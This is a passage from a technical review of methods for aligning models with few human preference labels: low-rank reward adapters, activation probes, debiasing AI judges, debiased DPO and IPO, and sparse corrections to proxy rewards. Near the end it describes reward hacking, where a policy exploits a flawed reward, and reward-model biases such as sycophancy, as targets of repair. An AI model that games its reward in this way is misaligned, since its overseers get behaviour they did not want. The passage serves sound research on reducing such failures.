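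There is little experimental evidence to settle these doubts. The preprint describes experiments as ongoing work, Zhu and colleagues mention none in the abstract of the ICML version, and the poster's example is the toy problem described earlier. The two-stage method is well motivated, but a developer should compare it with training on the true labels alone before adopting it.

### Many raters who share a few features

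Far fewer labels are enough if the correction is linear. Suppose a model computes $d$ features $f(x,y)$ of each prompt and response, and every rater's reward depends on the same $k$ combinations of them:

$$r_j(x,y) = w_j^\top B^\top f(x,y)$$

All raters share the $d \times k$ matrix $B$, and each rater $j$ has a separate vector $w_j$ of $k$ weights. The developer learns $B$ from the proxy raters and then needs to estimate only $k$ weights for a new rater.

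Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) analysed the corresponding problem for linear regression in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*. With $N$ labels from the sources in total and $n$ from the target, the error is of order

$$\frac{dk}{N} + \frac{k}{n}$$

in units of the noise variance, compared with $d/n$ for the target labels alone. With 4,096 features, 10 shared combinations, a million source labels and 500 target labels, this comes to about 0.06 instead of 8.2. Comparisons carry less information than the numerical labels in this analysis, so the actual errors would be larger, but the advantage of fitting 10 numbers instead of 4,096 remains. Unlike the bounds for a general adapter, the formula grows only in proportion to the dimension.

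The guarantee requires the source raters to be diverse. Suppose student doctors differ in how much they value thoroughness and brevity, but none of them considers drug interactions. A model can learn the first two features from their labels, but not the third. If the experienced doctor cares about drug interactions, no weighting of the first two features will capture that, and collecting more labels from the same students won't help.

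A feature that the students use only slightly is also hard to learn. If they give it a tenth of the weight they give the others, learning it equally well takes about a hundred times as many labels, because the standard error has to shrink in proportion to the weight. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2021) shows that the error in the shared features grows as the sources' weights in their least-used direction shrink. Recruiting a few raters with different priorities may therefore help more than recruiting many similar ones.

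Developers should therefore also record which rater gave each label. In this model, pooling all the proxy labels produces one reward function, which reveals one direction among the $d$ features. A new rater's labels could then only rescale that function.

In the theory of Zhu and colleagues, one group of students can be enough because the adapter works with the whole response distribution. Each response acts somewhat like a separate source, since its reward may depend on different facts about the patient. But three treatments have only two independent reward gaps, so in the linear case they can reveal at most two features of the patient.

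Several recent methods use this approach for individual users. *LoRe* (2025) learns a set of basis reward functions from many users, then holds them fixed and fits a new user's weights to a handful of comparisons. The basis can be a linear or more flexible function of a frozen reward model's final layer, and learning it can also involve small changes to earlier layers.

A handful of comparisons gives only a rough fit. Suppose there are five basis rewards whose gaps vary independently, and the user's true reward gaps have a standard deviation of 1. Fitting the five weights to 50 comparisons gives a typical error of about 0.7 in the predicted gap, and fitting them to 500 gives about 0.2. A developer with only a few comparisons from a new user would do well to pull that user's weights towards the average user's.

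*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) instead shares structure within the reward model's parameters. Each user's change to the parameters is a shared matrix times a personal one, $\Delta\Theta_i = B W_i$. If a layer has a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and the shared matrix has eight columns, each user still has 32,768 personal parameters for that layer. This method can express more kinds of disagreement than ten basis weights can, but it needs many more labels from each person.

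The sources can also be AI agents instead of people. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) builds a set of agents and uses regression to find the mix that best matches a population's survey answers. The method recovered population-level preferences from the American Trends Panel and the World Values Survey with limited data. A developer can deliberately choose a diverse set of agents, but the method so far handles only survey questions, with free-form responses left to future work.

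### Spread 500 labels through a model's activations

Pretraining may already supply a good enough encoder, so that the developer can skip the proxy labels and fit only the small adapter. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) tested a version of this in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*. They trained a linear probe on 500 labelled pairs, using activations from three layers near the middle of a language model, and used it to label up to 50,000 more pairs. They then trained the model on the probe's labels with DPO, IPO, CPO or KTO. The models had between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters.

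The probes matched 58% to 62% of the held-out labels on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. Galatolo and Beloucif consider this close to the ceiling because human annotators agree with each other about 63% of the time. But the consistency formula given earlier implies that a perfect judge could match up to about 75%, so there may be considerable room for improvement.

When the models judged the pairs themselves, none matched more than 51.2% of the labels on this dataset, even at 14 billion parameters. On the other two datasets, the 14-billion-parameter judge matched 89.9% of the labels for Nectar and 71.2% for UltraFeedback, compared with 75% to 80% and 60% to 63% for the probes. The labels in those datasets come from GPT-4, which gives a capable AI judge an obvious advantage. Probes seem most useful where the true raters' preferences differ from those of AI models.

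Galatolo and Beloucif also compared using 500 true labels through a probe with using the same 500 directly for DPO. Another AI model judged 500 pairs of outputs. The probe version won more often than it lost for four of the five models tested, but only two of the leads were clearly larger than sampling error: 47.0% to 28.6% for Qwen 3 14B and 41.2% to 30.2% for Llama 3.2 3B. As the direct version received more true labels, it generally overtook the probe version somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500, so with DPO the probe made 500 labels about as useful as two to five times as many used directly.

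The abstract's comparison with models trained on 50 to 100 times as many labels depends heavily on the training method. Four annotators judged 250 pairs of outputs, with these results for the models trained on the probe's labels.

| Model and method | Compared with training on | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, DPO | 50,000 original labels | 21.7% | 60.9% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | 50,000 original labels | 20.9% | 65.1% | 14.0% |
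| Llama 3.2 3B, IPO | 50,000 original labels | 76.2% | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, DPO | Random labels | 42.0% | 28.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | Random labels | 28.1% | 28.1% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IPO | Random labels | 52.6% | 26.3% | 21.1% |

With DPO, the annotators clearly preferred the models trained on the full set of original labels. They didn't clearly prefer models trained on the probe's labels even to those trained on random ones. The two tied exactly for Llama, and the probe's lead for Gemma is within sampling error. The study's caption gives 250 comparisons for each match-up, but the percentages don't fit that number, and the text describes 250 in total, or about 42 per match-up on average. The 76.2% result could come from just 16 wins, one tie and four losses.

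Other results in the study cast doubt on the IPO result. Galatolo and Beloucif write that the human and automated evaluations agree in direction on all six comparisons, but the automated judge preferred both alternatives over Llama 3.2 3B trained with IPO on the probe's labels. It also preferred the same model before any preference training, by 49.4% to 29.4%.

On Nectar and UltraFeedback, models trained with IPO on the probe's labels lost to models trained with IPO on random labels in all ten comparisons, even though the probe was right at least three-quarters of the time on Nectar. This is probably because IPO, with the settings used here, often damaged the models and did more damage when the labels were more consistent. If so, beating the original labels under IPO is weak evidence that the probe's labels are good. Better evidence comes from DPO, which, according to the automated judge,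 improved the starting model at all five sizes when trained on the probe's labels.

Label smoothing, which trains the model as if some labels might be wrong, reduced DPO's disadvantage. For the smallest model, raising the smoothing from 0 to 0.4 cut losses against the original labels from 63% to 32.8%. Wins rose only from 17% to 24.6%, and ties made up the rest of the difference. Smoothing may help mainly by keeping the model from fitting wrong labels too closely.

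The probe's mistakes on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback were concentrated in pairs whose two responses were similar in length. Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that these pairs are the most subjective, but a probe that relied partly on length would produce the same pattern. A developer can test for this by fitting the probe on pairs matched for length and checking whether its accuracy drops.

A result from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, is also relevant to the two-stage method. In a pretrained Llama model, the average activations for chosen and rejected responses were clearly separate. Most of that separation was gone after standard instruction and preference training. The evidence is mainly a plot of one small model, but it suggests that training on one group's preferences can blur distinctions needed to learn another group's.

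Training on proxy labels could do the same to the encoder before the developer freezes it. To check, the developer can fit one probe to the true labels using activations from before the proxy training and another using activations from after it. If the second probe is less accurate on held-out true labels, the adapter should read from the earlier model.

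## Correct an AI judge's labels with a random sample of human labels

An adapter can only repair distinctions that the proxy model still contains. Residual correction requires less of the proxy, because it treats an AI judge as a black box and measures its average error directly. The judge labels a large set of pairs, and both humans and the judge label a small random sample. The developer then adds the average human-minus-judge difference on the sample to the judge's average on the large set.

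*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended this idea from averages to regression coefficients and many other quantities. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the prediction-powered inference formula for a simple average is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976.

### Estimate how often humans prefer one model

Suppose a developer wants to know how often humans prefer model A's responses to model B's. Let $z$ be 1 if a human prefers A and 0 otherwise, and let $\tilde z$ be the judge's verdict on the same pair. With $N$ pairs that only the judge has labelled and $n$ that both have, the corrected estimate is

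$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde z_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big(z_j - \tilde z_j\big)$$

Suppose an AI judge picks A on 70% of 10,000 pairs. On 400 other pairs, the judge picks A 70% of the time and humans pick A 58% of the time. The corrected estimate of how often humans prefer A is then $0.70 + (0.58 - 0.70) = 0.58$.

If both sets of pairs come from the same distribution, the judge's two averages have the same expected value. These expected values cancel, so the expected value of $\hat p$ is the true human rate. This holds however inaccurate the judge is and whatever causes its errors.

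The judge's labels make the estimate more precise, even though the corrected estimate in this example equals the humans' own figure. If the judge had preferred A in 72% of the 400 pairs, that would suggest the sample happened to include more good responses from A than usual, and the formula would lower the estimate to 56%.

How much precision the judge adds depends on how often it disagrees with the humans. Suppose they disagree on 20% of pairs. To produce a 12-point difference, the judge must wrongly favour A on 16% and wrongly favour B on 4%. The difference $z - \tilde z$ then has variance $0.20 - 0.12^2 = 0.1856$, and the variance of the estimate is

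$$\frac{0.1856}{400} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{10{,}000} \approx 0.000485$$

A single human label has variance $0.58 \times 0.42 = 0.2436$, so the estimate is as precise as one from $0.2436/0.000485 \approx 502$ human labels. Using the judge's labels therefore improves precision about as much as adding 100 human labels to the original 400.

A better judge improves the estimate far more. If it wrongly favours A on 3% of pairs and B on 1%, so that it favours A on 60% of pairs where humans favour A on 58%, the 400 human labels give as precise an estimate as about 1,980 would without a judge. But if the first judge disagreed with humans on 30% of pairs, with the same 12-point bias, the 400 labels would be worth only 331, and the developer would do better to use the human labels alone. When the true rate is near 50%, a human label has a variance of about 0.25, and the difference between the human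 and judge labels has a variance close to their disagreement rate. This simple version therefore makes the estimate less precise when the judge disagrees with humans on more than about a quarter of pairs.

### Give a weak judge less weight

The remedy is to scale the judge's contribution by a tuning weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat p_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde z_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\tilde z_j\right)$$

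Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original formula, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. The bracket has an expected value of zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, show that the variance is smallest at

$$\lambda^\star = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z, \tilde z)}{(1 + n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde z)}$$

For the judge with 30% disagreement, the covariance is 0.084 and the variance is 0.21, so $\lambda^\star$ is about 0.38. The 400 human labels then give as precise an estimate as 461 would without the judge, instead of 331.

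| Disagreement | Squared correlation | Worth of 400 labels, untuned | Best $\lambda$ | Worth of 400 labels, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.84 | 1,980 | 0.89 | 2,110 |
| 20% | 0.35 | 502 | 0.61 | 604 |
| 30% | 0.14 | 331 | 0.38 | 461 |

The squared correlation between human and judge labels best predicts the benefit. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that when judge labels are plentiful, this squared correlation is approximately the share of human labels that the judge saves. The sign of the correlation doesn't matter, so with a negative $\lambda$, even a judge that tends to contradict humans can help.

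Based on simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. By this standard, the judge in the table that matches humans on 80% of pairs is borderline.

Sometimes no judge could reach a squared correlation of 0.4 with a single human label. If two humans agree at rate $c$ and the true rate is near 50%, the squared correlation can't exceed $2c - 1$, because the rest of the variation is disagreement between humans. This limit is 0.36 for experts who agree 68% of the time, and 0.26 for HH-RLHF, where annotators agree about 63% of the time.

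A developer can get more from a judge by using its probabilities instead of its votes. Suppose the earlier proxy, which divides true reward gaps by 5, judges pairs that all have a true gap of 2, with the better response equally likely to be A or B. Its single votes match human labels 57.5% of the time, which gives a squared correlation of about 0.02. Its probabilities, 60% or 40%, have a squared correlation of 0.58 with the human labels. The best $\lambda$ for these probabilities is nearly 4, so software that restricts $\lambda$ to between 0 and 1 would lose much of the benefit.

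In practice, the developer has to estimate $\lambda$ from the sample, and the guarantee that tuning $\lambda$ never does worse than using human labels alone holds only for large samples. Arawjo found that the estimate is unstable when there are few human labels. Arawjo's software pulls the estimate towards a more stable value and does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels.

An alternative is to measure the judge's accuracy separately on pairs where humans prefer A and pairs where they prefer B, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes. With 20% disagreement in the example, these accuracies are 93.1% and 61.9%, and the corrected rate is

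$$\frac{0.70 + 0.619 - 1}{0.931 + 0.619 - 1} = 0.58$$

This extends the earlier formula for random flips to a judge whose two error rates differ. It works when A wins more or less often in the labelled sample than in the target data, provided the error rates are the same in both. But dividing by 0.55 magnifies sampling error, and for some judges the developer would estimate the win rate more precisely from all the human labels alone.

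The correction matters even when agreement is high. Without it, the 4% judge's labels would give a rate of 60% with a standard error of 0.5 points, which is four standard errors from the truth. Arawjo found that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive from raw judge scores was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

### Keep the human sample random

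Suppose half of all pairs are easy and half are hard. The judge overstates A's win rate by 2 points on the easy pairs and 22 on the hard ones, or 12 on average. If humans label only easy pairs, for instance because the developer filtered the sample by confidence, the correction subtracts 2 points instead of 12. The corrected estimate is then 68% instead of 58%, and labelling more easy pairs won't bring it closer to 58%.

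If 90% of the labelled pairs are easy and 10% are hard, but the two kinds are equally common overall, reweighting can correct the estimate. Each easy pair gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and each hard pair a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$, which brings the estimated average error back to 12 points. However, the 400 weighted pairs give only about as much precision as 144 random ones. Humans can therefore label some kinds of pair more often than others, as long as every kind has a known, positive chance of selection, but no weight can correct for a kind that humans never label.

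The correction also has to be estimated on the same kind of prompts as the win rate it corrects. Suppose the judge overstates A's win rate by 16 points on medical prompts and 8 points on an equal number of other prompts. Subtracting the average, 12 points, from both leaves the medical rate 4 points too high and the other rate 4 points too low. Mozer shows that more labels can't reduce this bias and recommends a separate correction for each group. A similar problem arises if the judge changes between labelling the sample and labelling the large set, and providers often update their models without notice.

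Developers should measure a judge's errors on human labels that weren't used to train it, because the judge may fit its training labels better than new ones. For the probes described earlier, a developer can train a probe on half of the human labels and measure its errors on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results.

When the sample is random, the method works even when the judge is very bad. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a related method whose guarantee holds no matter when the developer stops labelling. In simulations, the guarantee still held when the judges shared a strong bias, made highly correlated errors, or all failed on the same 8% of cases.

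### Correct the DPO loss

The same formula works for a training loss. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, call their version debiased DPO, or DB-DPO. If $\ell(\pi; z)$ is the DPO loss of policy $\pi$ on a pair with label $z$, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\pi; \tilde z_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\big[\ell(\pi; z_j) - \ell(\pi; \tilde z_j)\big]$$

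The weight $w_j$ allows the human-labelled responses to come from a different source. If $\mu_{\text{AI}}$ is the policy that wrote the responses for the judge and $\mu_{\text{H}}$ the one that wrote those for the humans, then

$$w = \frac{\mu_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\mu_{\text{H}}(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\mu_{\text{AI}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\mu_{\text{H}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

This is density-ratio reweighting, and it plays the same role as the weights for easy and hard pairs. Public datasets rarely include the probabilities in the denominator, but a developer can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of pairs from each source, a pair that it assigns to the AI source with probability 0.8 gets a weight of $0.8/0.2 = 4$.

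For a single pair, let $a$ be the policy's score for the first response minus its score for the second. The DPO loss with label $z$ is $\log(1+e^a) - za$, so the bracket simplifies to $-(z - \tilde z)\,a$. This is zero when the judge and the human agree. When they disagree, it decreases linearly and without bound as the policy moves towards the human's choice, so a flexible model could make the training loss arbitrarily low by memorising the disagreements. Early stopping and a check on held-out human labels therefore matter more here than in ordinary DPO.

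Xia and colleagues prove a bound on the difference in true reward between the learned policy and the best one. Under their stronger conditions, it is of order

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\;\|\hat w - w\|\right)$$

where $v$ measures the complexity of the set of policies, $\nu$ is the rate of disagreement between judge and humans, and $\|\hat w - w\|$ is the error in the estimated weights. Cutting disagreement from 20% to 4% reduces the number of human labels needed for a given second term to a fifth. The third term doesn't shrink with more labels unless the weights improve.

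The proof assumes that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the set of policies contains the best one, that both sources use the same distribution of prompts, and that very large weights are rare. It also assumes that the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least $\epsilon$. If a language model has $10^{470}$ possible responses, $\epsilon$ is at most $10^{-470}$, so the bound helps to identify which errors matter but can't be used to predict their size.

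### Results with language models

Xia and colleagues tested DB-DPO on film reviews, summaries and dialogue. They deliberately biased the judges towards the first response, longer summaries, and text to which the judge itself assigned high probability. True labels made up 20% of the data and came from other models: a sentiment classifier for the reviews and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other tasks. A GPT model not used in training was a second evaluator for the summaries and dialogue. The table gives win rates against the starting model for reviews and against responses from the dataset for the other tasks.

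| Task and evaluator | Mixed labels, ordinary DPO | Mixed labels, DB-DPO | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, classifier | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Haiku | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Haiku | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

Across the experiments, DB-DPO closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to training on true labels. The gains on dialogue are roughly the size of the sampling error, and none of the error estimates include variation between training runs. On summaries, DB-DPO with 10% true labels did about as well as ordinary DPO with 30%. Estimating the weights instead of setting them all to 1 added only about half a point.

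The main comparisons don't include a model trained on the true labels alone, so they show only that correcting the judges' labels was better than using them uncorrected. The judges agreed with the true labels only 63% to 67% of the time. When estimating an average, an untuned correction gives a worse estimate than the true labels alone if agreement is below about 75%. The judge-labeled pairs may still have helped here, because their responses came from the model being trained and so covered what it was likely to write. A developer with a judge this weak should also try training on the true labels alone.

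### Correct the IPO objective

DPO can overfit when raters nearly always make the same choice, because the Bradley-Terry model then implies a very large difference in reward. IPO avoids this by maximising the probability that humans prefer the policy's response to the reference policy's, minus the KL penalty. DIPO, Xia and colleagues' debiased version of IPO, estimates that probability from the judge's labels on new responses and subtracts the judge's estimated bias.

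The weights in DIPO change during training. If a response has become three times as likely under the policy as it was in the human-labelled data, disagreements between the human and AI labels on that response count three times as much. The proofs assume unclipped weights, but in practice Xia and colleagues clip them to between 0.8 and 1.25. Clipping keeps a few pairs from dominating, but it also makes the correction undercount responses that training has made much more common. Widening the range to between 0.7 and 1.43 lowered the win rates.

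For a fixed policy, a version of the estimator that uses the judge's probabilities reaches the lowest possible variance in large samples, provided those probabilities approach the humans' as the sample grows. This result therefore doesn't apply to a judge with a lasting bias. The bound for the trained policy allows such a bias, but it includes a term for how far short of the best policy training stopped.

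On summaries, DIPO raised the win rate under Haiku to 69.8%, from 65.6% for IPO on mixed labels, but made no clear difference under GPT (67.0% against 67.7%). DIPO+, a variant that adds a second term based only on the true labels, reached 75.8% under Haiku and 72.2% under GPT. Xia and colleagues point out that this term also halves the effective KL penalty, so some of the gain may come from letting the policy move further from the reference.

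### Results with image models

In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did compare their method with training on human labels alone. They fine-tuned image generators on 5,000 pairs, of which 1,250 kept their human labels and 3,750 were labeled by Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images. The table gives results on pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of users' choices, where Qwen agreed with humans about 83% of the time. The scores come from PickScore, a model that predicts human preferences, and varied by less than 0.02 between random seeds.

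| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 judge, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 judge, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

The corrected models matched those trained on four times as many human labels. The theory for averages predicts a smaller gain, since with a judge of this quality 1,250 human labels should be as useful as about 1,860. But when ties were left out, human raters preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to the corrected one 54.0% of the time, and the corrected model to the uncorrected one 54.1% of the time overall. On a second dataset, where Qwen agreed with humans about 93% of the time, there was less to correct and the gains in PickScore were small.

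The written loss and the one that Pham and colleagues used in training differ in a helpful way. With a quarter of the pairs labelled by humans, the written loss is equivalent to a tuning weight of 0.75. In training, each batch contained equal numbers of human-labelled and judge-labelled pairs, which makes the loss

$$\ell_{\text{human}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\ell_{\text{judge, unlabelled pairs}} - \ell_{\text{judge, labelled pairs}}\big)$$

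This is a tuning weight of 0.5, whatever the judge's quality. For a judge with 83% agreement, the best weight for an average is also about 0.5. A developer with a much better or worse judge should use held-out human labels to choose the weight.

Poor judge labels can do harm even after correction. When Pham and colleagues flipped labels at random until only half were right, the corrected Stable Diffusion model scored 21.65, better than the uncorrected one (21.56) but worse than training on the 1,250 human labels alone. They don't claim that the method is always safe in finite samples. But labels from CLIP, an older model that matched humans only half the time, worked nearly as well as Qwen's. Such labels are on average uncorrelated with the human ones, so some of the method's advantage may come from something other than the information in the judge's labels.

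Their theorem shows that, with random labelling, the error shrinks in proportion to the total number of pairs even if the judge stays biased. But the constant in the bound grows with the inverse square of the labelled share. Labelling a quarter of the pairs makes the constant about 16 times larger than labelling all of them, which more than cancels the benefit of having four times as many pairs as were labelled. The theorem therefore shows that the method eventually reaches the right answer, but not that it saves labels.

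Pham and colleagues also enlarged the judge-labelled pool. Scores rose slightly until the pool reached about 39,000 pairs, but had fallen by the time it reached 99,000. The pairs were ranked by PickScore and added from the top down, so the human-labelled pairs, which came from the top 5,000, were no longer a random sample of the pool. The added pairs were also worse training data, since scores fell as the dataset grew even when all the labels were human.

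### Choose between residual correction and an adapter

Residual correction doesn't require the judge and the humans to share level sets. Even if the judge can't distinguish morning headaches from ordinary ones, a model can still learn the difference, because the residual-corrected loss includes the doctor's choices along with the full prompts. However, the model will need about as many true labels for those patients as it would without the judge.

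This correction also doesn't require the developer to know what causes the judge's errors. Guessing the cause wrong can make the judge worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, where longer summaries tended to be better. Removing the judge's supposed length bias cut its success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43 over 20 articles.

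An adapter is the better choice when the judge's errors follow a simple rule. The earlier judge that was wrong only about drug interactions agrees with the experts on 80% of prompts, so residual correction would reduce the number of true labels needed by roughly a third. But a few dozen true labels are enough to fit an adapter that reverses the judge's verdicts on that topic.

The developer can also combine the two methods by fitting an adapter on half of the true labels, applying it to the judge's output, and using the other half to measure the errors that remain. A better adapter leaves smaller errors and so gives a more precise estimate, but the estimate is unbiased even if the adapter is bad.

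## Learn what must be added to a proxy reward

Residual correction adjusts an average or a training loss. A developer can also correct the reward itself, by learning how much to add to the proxy reward for each response. This starts from an identity:

$$r(x,y) = \tilde r(x,y) + g(x,y)$$

It holds for every proxy, because $g$ is simply the true reward minus the proxy reward. (*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses the name "preference residual" for the same difference with the opposite sign.) To learn $g$, the developer keeps $\tilde r$ fixed and fits the sum $\tilde r + g$ to the true labels with the Bradley-Terry loss. The formula for the optimal policy then gives

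$$\pi^\dagger(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \tilde\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\,g(x,y)/\beta}$$

so the true policy is the proxy policy with each response reweighted by the correction.

Learning $g$ takes fewer true labels than learning $r$ only when $g$ is simpler than $r$. The true reward equals the proxy reward plus $g$ for any proxy, even a useless one. If the proxy gives every response the same reward, $g$ is the whole true reward. If the proxy's rewards are random, $g$ is harder to learn than $r$ because it also has to cancel the noise.

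Some simple errors need complicated additive corrections. If the proxy divides every reward by 5, the additive correction is $4\tilde r$, which is as complicated as the reward. A developer should therefore correct the scale first and then learn what must still be added.

### Fit a sparse difference

*Predicting with Proxies* (Bastani, 2018) analyzes the statistics for linear models. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features and that the proxy and true weights differ on only $s$ of them. The method has two steps.

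1. Fit all $d$ weights on the proxy data by ordinary regression. Call them $\tilde w$.
2. On the true data, choose the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(w) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j - \tilde w_j|$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on true label $i$. The penalty comes from the LASSO, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to exactly zero. It applies to the differences from the proxy weights, so most weights stay at their proxy values. The true weights can all be non-zero, in which case an ordinary LASSO on the true labels would be a poor choice because it would push useful weights to zero.

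Suppose two responses differ on 100 independent features, and that each feature difference and the true reward gap have a standard deviation of 1. The proxy gives length and formatting 0.5 too much weight each and is right about the other 98 features. With 1,000 true comparisons, the standard error on each weight is about 0.07. A penalty that ignores estimated weight errors below 0.21 removes nearly all the noise, and the two real errors of 0.5 are well above that threshold.

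The table gives the typical error in the predicted reward gap, assuming plentiful proxy labels. In the last column, the proxy's total error is the same size but spread evenly over all 100 features.

| Method | Proxy errs on two features | Proxy errs on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward alone | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| True labels alone | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average of the two | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Proxy plus sparse difference | 0.31 | 0.70 |
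| Same, then refit the two features without a penalty | 0.10 | – |

The penalty shrinks the two detected differences from 0.5 to about 0.29, which is why refitting helps so much. With only true labels, the developer would need about 50,000 to reach an error of 0.10.

When the errors cover all 100 features, each weight is off by 0.07, the same as its standard error, so no feature stands out and the penalty discards nearly all the differences. A weaker penalty reduces the error to about 0.59, which is still worse than a plain average.

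Bastani proves that the pattern is general. Let $\sigma$ be the noise in the true data and $\xi$ the largest acceptable total of the absolute errors in the weights. Ignoring constants, the numbers of true observations needed are

$$\frac{d^2\sigma^2}{\xi^2} \;\text{ without the method,} \qquad \frac{s^2\sigma^2}{\xi^2}\,\log^2\!\frac{d\sigma}{\xi} \;\text{ with it}$$

With $d = 100$, $s = 2$ and $\sigma = \xi$, these are 10,000 and about 85. Averaging the two sets of weights, or pooling the data and giving the true observations extra weight, can improve on the better single source by at most a constant factor, even with the best possible weighting.

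This saving requires the amount of proxy data to grow roughly with $s^2d^2$. The proof also assumes bounded weights and proxy data varied enough to identify every weight. The true data must make it possible to distinguish the features on which the two sources differ from the other features. If long answers in the true sample always had more headings, no method could tell a length bias from a formatting bias. The guarantee extends to logistic regression, which is equivalent to the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward.

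In a simulation with 100 features, 1,000 proxy observations and 150 true ones, Bastani found that the method did almost as well as an oracle given the sparse difference in advance. When the difference covered every feature, the method was only slightly better than reweighting the pooled data. It probably kept that small advantage because the differences varied in size, so a few were large enough to find.

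Two real datasets suggest that sparse differences occur. On the travel site Expedia, clicks are a plentiful proxy for bookings. A model of clicks and a model of bookings had similar weights on all 15 features except price, which deterred people from booking far more than from clicking. With samples of 10,000 search results, the method closed half the gap between the best simple combination and a model trained on more than two million results. It identified price as a source of bias in about 70% of trials.

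In the other dataset, Bastani predicted diabetes at one healthcare provider from 301 of its own patients and 980 from larger providers. The method again predicted best, and it identified differences between the providers. For example, the larger providers had recorded impaired fasting glucose for 4.6% of patients and the target provider for 0.6%, apparently because the target provider's doctors were less willing to make patients fast for the test. A developer could similarly read a sparse correction to a preference model as a short list of what the proxy raters get wrong.

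Similar corrections seem to work for the reward models used with language models. *One Bias After Another* reports that five high-quality reward models still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. A correction applied after training needed few labels and reduced the simpler biases without making the rewards worse overall. The correction was limited to biases that come from spurious correlations.

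### Repair a reward in rounds

A sparse linear difference requires a list of features that includes the proxy's mistakes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) replaces the list with a neural network. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), is for tasks with many steps, such as controlling traffic. The proxy is a handwritten reward function, and a preference compares two trajectories, which are complete records of what the agent did.

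Handwritten rewards often lead to reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high proxy reward by doing something the designer didn't want. For example, a fleet of self-driving cars rewarded for high average speed may block a motorway's on-ramp to keep slower traffic from joining.

PBRR starts with $g = 0$ and repeats four steps.

1. Train a policy on the current reward, $\tilde r + g$.
2. Sample $k$ trajectories from that policy and $k$ from a reference policy, such as a rough imitation of human behaviour.
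3. Collect true preferences on all $k^2$ pairs that contain one trajectory of each kind.
4. Train $g$ again from scratch on every preference so far.

Step 3 compares the trained policy's behavior with the reference policy's ordinary behavior. These comparisons are designed to expose the proxy's worst mistakes, because training pushes the policy toward whatever the current reward overrates.

For step 4, let $D^+$ be the pairs that the original proxy ranks correctly and $D^-$ the pairs it gets wrong. Write $\tau_w$ for the preferred trajectory, $\tau_l$ for the other one, and $g(\tau)$ for the total correction along a trajectory. The loss is

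$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\tilde r + g) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_w)^2 + g(\tau_l)^2\big] \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_w)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which assumes only that preferences depend on the difference in total reward. The second penalizes any correction where the proxy already ranks the pair correctly. It assumes that a proxy with the right ranking also has roughly the right rewards, which isn't true if, for example, the proxy rewards are on a different scale from the true ones.

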